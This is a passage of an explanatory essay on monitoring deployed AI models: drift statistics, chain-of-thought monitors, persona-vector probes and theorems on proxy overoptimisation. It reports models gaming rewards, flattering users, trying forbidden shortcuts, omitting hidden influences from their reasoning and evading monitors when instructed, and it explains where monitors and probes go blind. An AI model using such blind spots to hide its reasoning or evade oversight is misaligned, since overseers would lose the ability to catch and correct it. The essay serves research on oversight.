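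Solozobov changed the five later windows in three ways, making each change stronger from one window to the next, and checked whether a combined score from the monitors responded.

| What Solozobov changed | Kind of drift | Windows in which the monitors detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise to three features | Data drift | 5 of 5 |
| Added noise and flipped some of the fraud labels | Both | 5 of 5 |
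| Relabelled fraudulent transactions as legitimate, features untouched | Concept drift | 0 of 5 |

In the last case, the recorded fraud rate fell from 3.6 per cent in the first altered window to 0.2 per cent in the fifth, but the monitors gave exactly the same readings as on unaltered data. The readings could not have differed, because Solozobov flipped the labels without changing the features, and the monitors don't use the labels. This result is therefore no evidence of how often real fraud changes without affecting the features. Criminals who change tactics may also change the amounts they charge or the shops they use, which would leave some trace in the features.

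The perfect scores in the other two rows are also easier to get than they look. Solozobov counted a detection when the combined score fell more than 0.05 below the score for the same window without the added noise. A bank has no unaltered copy of this month's transactions to compare with, so it would see only the score itself. That score fell from 0.75 to 0.29 over the five windows even in the unaltered data, largely because the formula counts older and less complete labels as weaker evidence.

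### Departures that do no harm

Many shifts that detectors find make no difference to performance. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, examines four datasets, including bank marketing and hospital readmission, on which any loss of accuracy stayed below the study's harm threshold of about 4.8 percentage points. Five standard detectors all clearly detected the shift. Although the study's own test is meant to find harmful shifts, it also detected the shift on every dataset with at least one of the two models used. Solozobov also cites Eck and colleagues, who studied models that a company used in its supply chain. Every significance test they ran was highly significant, but none of the shifts mattered to the business.

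Even an important shift can have several explanations. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shop that uses a model to predict which customers will leave, and sees a sudden drop in recorded page visits by younger users. If a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers has temporarily skewed the traffic, the engineers should wait. If a competitor's sale has changed how younger people shop, the model needs retraining. If a database change has corrupted the records, retraining would make the model learn from bad data. The alarm is the same in all three cases, so the engineers need other information, such as the marketing calendar and the error logs.

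*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the effect of a shift by reproducing it in old data with known answers. For instance, if the share of gift returns has doubled, the shop could double the weight of gift returns in last year's checked conversations and recalculate how often the assistant was right. To reproduce a shift correctly, the engineers have to know whether the customers changed or the records went wrong. Separating these two sources generally improved the estimates in experiments with simulated faults. But the answers are from last year, so this kind of test would have missed the new refund rule.

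### Estimating performance while the outcomes are missing

Operators who cannot see the correct answers have several ways around the problem, each with its own assumption.

A bank can estimate total fraud from early outcomes. A few customers report fraud within days, and the bank can extrapolate from those reports. This works if early reports are typical of later ones and people keep reporting at the same speed. If the bank makes reporting easier, early reports will rise without any increase in fraud. Waiting for complete outcomes avoids these assumptions but, according to Solozobov's figures, takes 30 to 180 days for fraud and one to three years for loans.

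They can also use the model's own confidence. A model is *calibrated* if, for example, 90 per cent of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 90 per cent are right. The average confidence of a calibrated model therefore estimates its accuracy, even when nobody has the correct answers to check against. If unfamiliar questions make the model less confident, the estimate falls, as it should. But in March the assistant would have been as confident about the 30-day refund period as it was in February, so the estimate would have stayed high while accuracy fell. The method assumes that the model stays calibrated after a change, so it fails under concept drift, which destroys calibration.

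*On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) proposes counting how many cases fall in the region where the classifier is uncertain. On ten datasets, this gave far fewer false alarms than watching the inputs directly. The method relies on harmful changes pushing more cases into that region, which a new refund rule would not do.

More recent methods try to flag only harmful shifts. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses disagreement between models. If two models give different answers to a question with one correct answer, at least one of them is wrong, so growing disagreement is a sign of growing error. The method looks for cases where the inputs have changed and the model does worse on them. When the inputs are the same as before, two models that learned the old refund policy will agree on the same false promise, and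 the method will miss the error. Amoukou and colleagues instead train a second model to estimate the first one's errors. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, object that label-free methods of this kind need assumptions about calibration that are hard to check.

Zhang and colleagues would instead pay for a few correct answers. Their method combines a large sample that only a grading model has judged with a small one that a person has judged as well:

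estimated error rate = grader's rate on the large sample + (person's rate − grader's rate on the small sample).

Suppose the shop's grader marks 3 per cent of 3,000 replies as wrong. An employee checks another 100 replies against the current refund policy and finds 12 per cent wrong, but the grader marked only 2 per cent of those 100 as wrong. The corrected estimate of the error rate is 3 + (12 − 2) = 13 per cent. This correction removes the grader's bias on average, however bad the grader is. A good grader also makes the estimate less noisy.

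In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues monitored a small language model that answered questions, with one human-checked answer and 15 unchecked ones at each step. They introduced harder questions at step 200, and the average error passed the tolerated limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, and a method that used only the checked answers raised one at about step 530. Detection therefore depended mainly on the checked answers, and adding the grader brought the alarm forward by only about 30 steps. In a similar test on images, a method that had no access to correct answers never raised an alarm.

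These alarms came more than 200 steps late, partly because the method tracks the average error since monitoring began. Suppose the shop's assistant has had an error rate of 5 per cent for 300 days when the rate jumps to 15 per cent, and the shop tolerates an average of 7 per cent. The average will take 75 days to pass that limit, even with perfect measurement. If the jump comes after only 30 days, the average will take about a week to pass it. An operator who cares about sudden faults should therefore restart the average regularly.

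The method guarantees a limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm, which Zhang and colleagues mostly set at 25 per cent. The guarantee holds for any kind of drift, but only if the checked answers are a random sample of current traffic and the people checking them are right. An employee using last year's refund policy, for example, would make the same mistakes as the grader.

| Method | January: more refunds, all correct | March: old answers, new refund rule |
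|---|---|---|
| PSI of refund promises | Rises to 0.16 | No change |
| Average confidence | No change if gift returns are familiar | No change |
| Disagreement between models trained on the old policy | No change if gift returns are familiar | No change |
| Early complaints and disputes | May rise with the number of returns | Rise once the shop refuses refunds |
| A random sample checked against the current policy | No change | Errors appear as soon as the sample contains affected replies |

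For the shop, the small checked sample is the best complement to broad statistics, but it is expensive and measures only the kind of error the employee checks for.

### False alarms

The more indicators an operator watches, the more often one of them will cross its threshold by chance. Suppose the shop tracks 100 independent indicators, each with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm on any day. The chance of a day with no false alarms is 0.99 to the power of 100, or 37 per cent, so the engineers will get at least one false alarm on 63 per cent of days, and about 365 false alarms a year. If the assistant develops one real fault a year, they will probably have stopped paying attention by the time it appears. Practitioners call this *alert fatigue*, and Leest and colleagues list it among the three main difficulties of monitoring.

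The shop could set stricter thresholds. If each indicator has a 0.01 per cent chance of a false alarm a day, there will be at least one false alarm among the 100 indicators on about 1 per cent of days. But stricter thresholds miss more real faults. The table gives the average time to detection if an indicator's readings follow a normal distribution, its noise is independent from day to day, and only high readings raise an alarm.

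| Size of the fault, compared with the daily noise | Threshold at 1 per cent | Threshold at 0.01 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 1.3 days | 4.2 days |
| 1 standard deviation | 11 days | About 10 months |

Large faults are still easy to find, but small ones can go undetected for most of a year. A better compromise for large faults is to keep the 1 per cent threshold and alert staff only when the same indicator crosses it two days in a row. This also reduces false alarms to about 0.01 per cent per indicator, and finds the larger fault after 3.1 days on average.

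Real indicators are rarely independent. If 20 of them depend on the number of customers, one busy day may set off all 20. False alarms then come in bunches, so more days have none, but the average number of alarms is the same.

Comparing the frequency of every word is an extreme case of broad monitoring. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and a 1 per cent threshold, about 500 words would raise an alarm by chance after every update. A far stricter threshold would remove nearly all of these and still catch the increase in "goblin". If the word used to appear 100 times in a million replies, it would now appear 275 times, which is far beyond chance. Real changes in other words are a harder problem. Many words will have changed in frequency because of new products, the season or the news, and no threshold can remove those. Someone still has to read the list, or have a model search the conversations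 behind it, and decide that the increase in "goblin" needs explaining.

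## The third view: measure the model's reasoning and internal states

A list of words that have become more common shows what changed in a model's answers but not why. OpenAI could explain the goblins only after tracing them to a reward used in training. Supporters of the third view want to get closer to the cause by measuring the text a model writes before it answers and the numbers it computes along the way.

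Supporters of this view argue that very different causes can produce the same output. Suppose the shop's assistant tells a customer that the guarantee covers water damage. It may have relied on an outdated copy of the guarantee, or it may have agreed because the customer seemed annoyed. The reply is the same word for word, but the two causes need different remedies. The chain of thought might contain a reference to a clause of the guarantee in one case and to the customer's mood in the other, so a monitor that reads it could tell the two cases apart.

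Measuring near the cause could also give an earlier warning. An assistant that has become too eager to agree will still be right whenever the customer is right. If only one customer in 50 states a false belief, the replies to the other 49 will look normal, but the eagerness might already show in the model's reasoning or internal states.

This advantage applies only to causes inside the model. For example, the new refund rule in March did not change the assistant's reasoning or internal states.

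### Reading the chain of thought

In chain-of-thought monitoring, a language model called the monitor reads what another model wrote while working and answers a question about it, such as whether that model cheated on a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model the company released in September, compares three kinds of monitor, all of which can read the task.

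| Monitor | What else it reads |
|---|---|
| Action-only | The model's commands, their results and its final output |
| Reasoning-only | The chain of thought |
| Full-context | The chain of thought, the commands and the outputs |

An action-only monitor is often enough to catch destructive behaviour, because a command that deletes a database is incriminating by itself. It is much less useful when a model does badly on a test and the developer wants to know whether the model lacked the ability or held back on purpose.

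The comparison uses tests that Guan and colleagues published in December 2025 as part of OpenAI's research on monitoring. In an *intervention* test, researchers make a change, such as adding a hint to a question, and the monitor has to determine whether the change influenced the answer. In a *process* test, the model gets a task that can be solved in only a few ways, such as a problem that requires a particular theorem, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In an *outcome-property* test, the monitor predicts a property of the output that researchers can measure reliably, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

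OpenAI has released data and code from this work so that other developers can report comparable results. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has since used them to compare a new model, Beam, with GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model of similar size. Beam matched GLM-5.3-Flash on the process tests.

### How detection is scored

The main score multiplies two rates:

score = true positive rate × true negative rate.

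The true positive rate is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags. The true negative rate is the share of cases without the property that the monitor does not flag. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A monitor that flags 80 per cent of the cheating and does not flag 95 per cent of the honest work scores 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76.

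The score doesn't account for how rare the misbehaviour is. Suppose 34 of 54,218 coding tasks involve a serious violation. A monitor with those rates would catch about 27 of them and raise about 2,700 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. An operator therefore needs to know both rates separately, and roughly how common the misbehaviour is.

Many hints in intervention tests have no effect, so researchers run each question with and without the hint and discard the weak cases. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), for example, drops those in which the intervention changes the output less than 5 per cent of the time. Researchers then need fresh responses for scoring, because the responses used to select a question tend to exaggerate the hint's effect. Even if a hint had no effect on any of 100 questions, the hinted answer would by chance appear more often with the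 hint on some of them. Scoring those same responses would penalise the monitor for missing an influence that didn't exist.

Even when a hint clearly works, nobody can be sure which answers it changed. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) counts an outcome as caused by an intervention only if it would not have occurred otherwise. If a model picks the hinted option 20 per cent of the time without the hint and 60 per cent with it, up to a third of the answers that match the hint might have been the same without it. A monitor that does not flag those answers may be right, but a scorer who assumes the hint influenced every matching answer will count them as misses.

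### What the reasoning adds and what it leaves out

Guan and colleagues found that monitors with access to a model's reasoning do substantially better than monitors given only its actions, and that detection generally improves as models write more. OpenAI reports the same pattern in its tests of Astra.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested open-weight reasoning models on questions with misleading hints. When the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence, a monitor that read only the final answer would have missed it in 55.4 per cent of cases, and in over 90 per cent for two of the models. The answer alone mentioned the hint in only 0.5 per cent of cases.

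The reasoning can omit the cause too. In 11.8 per cent of the influenced cases in that study, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged the hint. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) suggests that whether a monitor can still detect the hint's influence depends on the task. On school maths problems, the written working failed to match the model's answer 79 per cent of the time when a hint had changed that answer, compared with 4 per cent when the hint had made no difference, so a monitor could look for the mismatch. On a second dataset, where the reasoning was more open-ended, the model could usually write a plausible case for whichever answer the hint favoured. The figures there were 26 and 7 per cent, and reading the reasoning gave the monitor no advantage.

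Detection also depends on how researchers produce the behaviour. In most tests, they instruct the monitored model to misbehave, and the instruction tends to appear in its reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) compares these tests with others where a detail of the context changes the model's behaviour without any instruction. Without the instruction, detection was 41 to 46 percentage points lower in two of the four settings and 11 points lower in a third. The shop's assistant is also uninstructed, since nobody tells it to endorse false claims and a customer's annoyed tone may be enough to make it do so. Scores from tests with explicit instructions therefore probably overstate how well a monitor would detect the shop's problem.

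### Directions in activation space

Monitors can also measure a model's internal states directly. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every word or part of a word. In a small model the list might have 4,096 numbers, which we can treat as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Some traits correspond roughly to directions in this space, so if a model becomes more sycophantic, its activations should move along the sycophancy direction.

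Chen and colleagues called these directions *persona vectors* in a 2025 paper. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that their software can find one from nothing more than a written description of the trait. For flattery, the procedure goes like this:

1. Write opposite instructions, such as "agree with whatever the customer believes" and "correct the customer's mistakes".
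2. Run the model on the same questions under each instruction.
3. Average the activations for each group at a chosen layer.
4. Subtract one average from the other.

The result is

v = (average activation with the trait) − (average activation without it).

Features common to both groups, such as topic and language, largely cancel out. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applied this method to 53 traits.

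Suppose each activation has two numbers instead of 4,096, and that the flattering replies average (5, 3) and the frank ones (1, 0). The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives the direction of length 1, d = (0.8, 0.6). Before an update, the assistant's average activation on a fixed set of neutral questions is (2, 1), and its position along d is 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.2. After the update, the average is (3, 2) and the position is 3.6. The average activation has moved 1.4 units towards flattery, although nobody has yet seen the assistant flatter a customer.

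There is some evidence that such directions influence behaviour, not just correlate with it. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes experiments in which adding activation along a harmful persona's direction made a model misbehave and subtracting it suppressed the misbehaviour. The directions also seem fairly durable. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), directions taken from early in a model's training could still steer the finished model, which suggests that an operator need not find them again after every small update.

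The questions have to stay the same from one measurement to the next. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked how far models moved from their usual assistant persona during conversations and found that their position depended most on the latest user message. Requests for technical explanations kept the models close to that persona, while users' disclosures of emotional vulnerability moved them away. If the shop measured live conversations, a week of upset customers could shift the reading without any change in the assistant.

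### Tracking a model during training

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses seven such directions to look for *emergent misalignment*. This occurs when training a model on a narrow task, such as giving harmful medical advice, also makes it misbehave on unrelated questions.

The seven traits were honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, the team wrote five instructions that expressed it and five that contradicted it, then combined every instruction with 30 questions, which gave 150 activations for the trait and 150 against it. They computed the directions once, before training began. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model, averaged the activations and recorded how far the average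 had moved along each direction.

These seven numbers do not directly measure whether an AI model has become dangerous, so the team trained a statistical model to predict the share of misaligned answers from them. They used four sets of training data and tested the statistical model on three others. They called a checkpoint, a saved version of the AI model, dangerous if more than 6 per cent of its scored answers were misaligned. The test covered 468 checkpoints from four AI models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

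| What the monitor used | Missed, out of 217 dangerous checkpoints | False alarms, out of 251 safe checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| All seven trait directions | 4 | 5 |
| One persona vector for "evil" | 8 | 64 |
| Size of the overall shift in activations | 52 | 5 |
| Training loss, the usual measure of progress in training | 102 | 40 |

The choice of directions mattered a great deal. The monitor missed 37 per cent of the dangerous checkpoints with seven unrelated directions, such as humour and formality, and 44 per cent with seven random ones.

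The team also checked that the monitor was detecting dangerous training and not just any training. They trained each model on dangerous advice about extreme sports and, separately, on harmless answers to the same questions. In two of the four models, the harmless training moved the activations about 65 to 72 per cent as far as the dangerous training did. The monitor still raised false alarms on only 0.9 per cent of safe checkpoints and missed 6.2 per cent of dangerous ones, because the two kinds of training produced different patterns across the seven directions.

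These results are evidence that internal measurements distinguish more situations, but little evidence that they give earlier warning. Across 24 dangerous training runs, the monitor's first alarm came before the model's answers became measurably misaligned in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four, for a median lead time of zero. The monitor is mainly useful because measuring activations takes few resources, so a developer can do it at every checkpoint and run the more demanding tests of behaviour only after an alarm.

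Other work may offer stronger evidence of early warning. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a method by Parekh that finds harmful training data from changes in a model's internal states. It also cites Parekh's claim that when less than 7.5 per cent of the training data is harmful, the model's output shows no visible trace of it. But the paper observes that Parekh, Nghiem and colleagues, and the original work on persona vectors do not report a null test, which would show how much the readings vary when nothing has changed. Without that test, an operator can't tell a small drift from noise.

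### What a silent probe leaves open

A *probe*, meaning any measurement of a particular trait from activations, detects only movement along its own direction. Suppose the update in the two-number example had moved the assistant's average from (2, 1) to (2.6, 0.2). Its position along d would still be 2.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 2.2, so the probe would show no change. With seven directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the average can move in 4,089 independent directions without changing any of the readings. An operator who chooses probes is again choosing from a list of known concerns, and probes for honesty and sycophancy would probably have missed the goblins.

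Averaging can also miss a model that behaves differently only on rare inputs, because such a model may look normal on 115 neutral prompts. Nghiem and colleagues make no claims about deliberately hidden behaviour of this kind.

A probe that raises no alarm is also weak evidence of safety if nobody has tested it on the model in question. The team's monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint when applied to a larger model, Qwen 14B, without recalibration. Suppose an update has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. If the monitor catches 98 per cent of dangerous updates and falsely flags 2 per cent of safe ones, the absence of an alarm lowers that chance to about 0.2 per cent. If it catches none, as on Qwen 14B, the chance stays at about 10 per cent. Recalibrating the monitor on Qwen's own training data cut the share of missed checkpoints to 16 per cent, but this required examples of dangerous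 training and did not fix the monitor when the starting model was already misaligned.

### Keeping the reasoning out of the reward

Developers who find worrying reasoning may want to train it away. Suppose the shop's engineers penalise the assistant whenever its reasoning mentions pleasing the customer. The assistant can avoid the penalty either by no longer endorsing false claims or by still endorsing them without mentioning the reason. If the monitor's alarms fall from 5 per cent of conversations to 0.1 per cent, the engineers won't know which happened. A penalty based on a probe would create the same ambiguity. In the fourth view, this is one example of how measures become less reliable when systems are optimised against them.

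One precaution is to hide the model's reasoning from the grader that assigns rewards during training, so that the grader sees only answers and actions. The monitor's alarms go to staff, who look for the underlying cause, such as a reward that favours agreement. Training then puts no direct pressure on the model to remove evidence from its reasoning. This precaution may not be enough. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that Astra's training put no significant direct pressure of this kind on its reasoning, but the reasoning still became less informative.

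Monitoring several channels helps when they omit different things. In Patient Opinion, one of OpenAI's tests on health questions, a change the researchers introduced shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning presented what looked like an independent argument. The influence was hard to detect by monitoring the reasoning alone, yet Astra's final answers mentioned it more often than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When open-weight models were given the misleading hints, the evidence of influence was mostly in their reasoning and missing from their answers.

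More text can also mislead a monitor. On some coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol tried a forbidden shortcut and then removed it, so the final program didn't contain it. The monitor still raised a false alarm because the abandoned attempt appeared in the reasoning.

### The decline reported for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had earlier found it reassuring that models were bad at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning (*Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*). A model that can't shape its reasoning on request probably can't keep evidence out of it either. Astra is much better at controlling its reasoning. When told to follow a rule in its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters, it succeeded in 60.9 per cent of cases where the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words) long. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 16.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 in 1.7 per cent.

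This kind of control is a rough proxy for how well monitors will work. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared control with monitor performance across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the rule the model had to follow and the monitoring test used. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats measures of reasoning quality as leading indicators and the monitor's detection rate as the lagging indicator that ultimately matters, since readable reasoning is useful only if a monitor can detect dangerous behaviour from it.

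Astra's detection scores fell too. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the decrease in monitorability among the most important facts about the launch. According to the system card, reasoning-only monitors did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most reasoning lengths, and full-context monitors did worse at most output lengths. Action-only monitors did better on Astra, although OpenAI attributes part of that gain to flaws in the comparison. OpenAI also found that Astra can sometimes evade monitors when instructed to, though probably not on tasks that require written reasoning.

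Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its reasoning was often short or empty, and the gap narrowed when it wrote more. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested Astra before release, estimated the model's time horizon on competition maths problems at 30.9 minutes without written reasoning, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure. But if a model can do more without writing out its reasoning, a monitor will have less to read, even if no grader penalised that reasoning.

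OpenAI doesn't yet know why Astra gained so much control over its reasoning, but it is "quite confident" that changes in the model's architecture were not responsible. Architecture may matter more in later models. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts who worry that Astra's design, which uses looped Transformers, will encourage other companies to build models whose reasoning nobody can read. One of them, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability.

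OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because its tests indicated that the model was better behaved. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, its monitor flagged 34 serious violations by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's lower monitorability makes this comparison harder to interpret, because the monitor may have missed more of Astra's violations. But missed violations would explain the whole difference only if the monitor were less than half as likely to catch a violation by Astra as one by GPT-5.6 Sol. That seems unlikely for violations such as deleting a user's data, which are visible in the model's actions, so at least part of the improvement is probably real.

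Companies that buy access to a model, unlike its developer, usually can't measure its activations and may get only summaries of its reasoning. In the UK institute's longest simulated hacking tests, up to 80 per cent of Astra's summaries were missing. The shop might therefore have to rely on its model supplier to measure both the model's reasoning and its internal states.

OpenAI now monitors all use of Astra that involves tools, but regards the model's own alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. It is investigating activation monitoring as an alternative to reading the reasoning. OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary on the system card, predicts that within a year the monitoring will very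 probably be unable to do the job OpenAI now gives it.

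## The fourth view: a fixed set of indicators fails under optimisation

Supporters of the fourth view expect any fixed set of indicators to fail once people use it to train a system or choose between its versions. The training or selection then favours any change that raises the measured quantities, even one that damages something nobody measures. They therefore want operators to keep changing the measures, or to keep some of them out of training, rather than look for a better fixed set as supporters of the other three views do.

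Their best argument is that optimisation gives unmeasured changes a direction. Random shocks partly cancel out, so flattery in the shop's model typically drifted from its baseline by only ten times the size of a weekly shock in 100 weeks. If shocks of that size had all pushed the same way, it would have moved ten times as far. Suppose the shop trains its assistant on customers' ratings, as OpenAI partly did with GPT-4o. Customers who are wrong about their guarantee give better ratings when the assistant agrees with them, so each round of training can raise its ratings by making it agree more often and give fewer honest corrections.

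### A shared budget

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turn this argument into a theorem. They describe the world by a list of L attributes that a person cares about. The person's utility U rises with every attribute, but so does a cost function C, and a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0. Increasing one attribute therefore eventually requires reducing another. Each attribute also has a lower bound. The system maximises a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes.

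The paper's example is a website that recommends posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy, because well-being is extremely hard to measure. Suppose each attribute starts at 5 and cannot fall below zero. Utility is then 20, and the squares already add up to 100. If the system maximises the sum of revenue and engagement, each rises to about 7.1, the other two fall to zero, and utility drops to about 14.1.

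The first theorem is that if the process settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lower bound. If the process settled in a state where well-being was still above its minimum, reducing well-being slightly would free resources without changing the proxy, which does not depend on well-being. Using those resources to increase advertising revenue would then raise the proxy. The original state therefore didn't maximise the proxy, so the process can't have settled there.

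Whether this does any harm depends on how bad the lower bounds are, which the second theorem addresses. A set of states is *compact* if it includes its boundary and does not extend forever in any direction. The theorem concerns the set of all states that satisfy the cost constraint and have a utility of at least u, ignoring the lower bounds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this set is compact for every u if and only if, for any incomplete proxy, any attribute it omits and any level of utility, however low, optimisation eventually brings utility down to that level or below, provided the attribute's lower bound is low enough. Loosely, the compactness condition means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.

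### Neth's example

The philosopher Sven Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, illustrates the model with two features, happiness x and beauty y. Neither can fall below zero, and

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

true value = x + y

proxy = x.

Each increase of 1 in a feature doubles the resources it requires. The true value is highest, at 6.64, when x and y are both about 3.32. An optimiser that maximises only x reduces y to 0, which still requires 2⁰ = 1 unit of resources, and uses the remaining 19 for x. That gives x = log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25, which is also the true value because y is 0.

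This lowers true value from 6 to 4.25 if the starting point is (3, 3), but raises it from 4 to 4.25 if the starting point is (2, 2).

The path an optimiser takes also matters. Both starting points leave some of the budget unused, and the optimiser might use that up before it starts to reduce y.

| Start | True value at the start | After using the spare budget | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 6.58, at (3.58, 3) | 4.25 |
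| (2, 2) | 4 | 6, at (4, 2) | 4.25 |

In both cases, true value rises and then falls, while the proxy rises throughout. From (4, 2), further optimisation removes all the remaining beauty to gain another 0.25 units of happiness. Someone who compared only the start and end of the second row would see a small improvement in true value and miss that it had been much higher in between.

### Objections to the theorem

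Neth accepts the first theorem but makes two objections to the second. One is that the theorem guarantees harm only if some lower bound is low enough, and real lower bounds may not be that low. Compactness holds in the example, yet the optimiser improves on (2, 2) because y cannot fall below zero. If y could fall to −3, the final value would be about 1.3, and if y could fall without limit, true value could too.

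The other objection is that compactness excludes every utility function that cannot fall below some level. With such a function, every state that satisfies the cost constraint has at least that much utility. The set of those states is unbounded, since the attributes can fall indefinitely once we ignore their lower bounds, so it is not compact. But proxies can fail even when utility has a lower limit. Neth converts x + y to a scale from 0 to 1 without changing which states are better than others. The best state is still (3.32, 3.32) and the optimiser still ends at (4.25, 0), but the theorem no longer applies.

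Neth proposes two conditions to replace compactness:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every best possible state, at least one unmeasured feature is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then never gives the best result.
- *Actual Balance*: some unmeasured feature is above its minimum today, and every possible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy then ends below the starting point.

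In the example, Minimal Balance holds from any starting point. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3) but fails at (2, 2), which matches what happened to true value from each start. Actual Balance also requires only a ranking of states, not a numerical utility. The shop could apply it by asking whether an assistant that never corrected a customer, no matter how pleasant, would be worse than the current one. If so, the model predicts that optimising for ratings alone will eventually leave the shop worse off.

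The results show only that the harm arrives eventually, which is a serious limitation. Neth points out that working out how soon it arrives requires further assumptions about the optimiser.

A system that partly shares its designer's goals would do less damage. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, assume that an AI agent divides limited effort between measured and unmeasured qualities, and responds partly to the evaluation and partly to what the designer wants. They prove that the agent puts too little effort into the unmeasured qualities, though it may still put in some. Suppose there are two equally important qualities, each equal to the square root of the effort spent on it, and only the first is measured. If the evaluation and the designer's goals influence the agent equally, it spends 80 per cent of its effort on the first quality and 20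 per cent on the second, and total quality is about 5 per cent below the best possible. If only the evaluation influences the agent, it spends all its effort on the first quality, and the loss is 29 per cent.

Critics on AI safety forums doubt that deep learning drives unspecified variables to extremes. Most of a neural network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, do not grow to extreme values, and in theoretical models of very wide networks the average parameter hardly changes during training. Training a system heavily on a measure also does not necessarily make the system pursue that measure. GPT-3's training pushed it hard towards predicting text accurately, but it would not pick the most predictable texts if someone let it choose its own training data.

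The argument about parameters is the weaker of the two, because the attributes in the theorem are things like honesty, and small changes to many parameters can add up to a large change in how honest a model is. The argument about GPT-3 is better, because the theorem assumes an optimiser that gets as close as possible to the highest value of the proxy. Real training may stop long before then, or never find the strategies that would score highest. Experiments are needed to measure how much harm it does by the time it stops.

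### A complete list with the wrong weights

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that measuring everything that matters is not enough to escape the theorem. They call a proxy catastrophic if optimising it without limit brings true value to its lowest possible level, however the optimiser works.

The first result is that in a world with finitely many states, none of them perfect, a catastrophic proxy exists if the proxy is allowed to be wrong about even one state. For example, suppose an agent controls two railway switches, and one of the four settings causes a crash. A proxy that is right about the other three settings but gives the crash the highest score is catastrophic. In a continuous world, such a proxy exists however small and rare its errors are required to be. The proof constructs one by adding a very narrow spike to the true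 value function at the worst state.

The third result covers proxies that include every attribute but weigh them differently from the person. Such a proxy can lead to a bad outcome if and only if there is a bad state on the frontier, the set of states where no attribute can rise without another falling. In Neth's example, if the proxy is 4x + y, the optimiser ends at (4, 2), which has a true value of 6. If the proxy is 19x + y, the optimiser ends at (4.25, 0), as it would if the proxy left out beauty.

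Cross and colleagues prove that these proxies exist but don't show that training is likely to produce them, and they concede that their spike is not very natural. The result about weights is more useful in practice. If the shop adds a penalty for false assurances to the assistant's training reward but gives it too little weight, the assistant may flatter customers almost as much as before.

### Experiments on overoptimisation

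Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, observed the rise and fall in real training. They trained language models to answer medical questions, using a list of weighted criteria for each question. A cheap language model, the training judge, decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Every 20 training steps, the team tested the model on separate medical questions, and both the training judge and a stronger judge graded the answers. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much, and its grades did not affect training.

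For a model with 8 billion parameters, both scores rose at first. Around step 240, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 per cent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 percentage points from its peak within 600 steps. Greater strictness alone would have lowered the stronger judge's scores throughout, but it would not explain why they fell while the training judge's scores rose. The stronger judge also makes errors, though, and these may have changed as the answers did.

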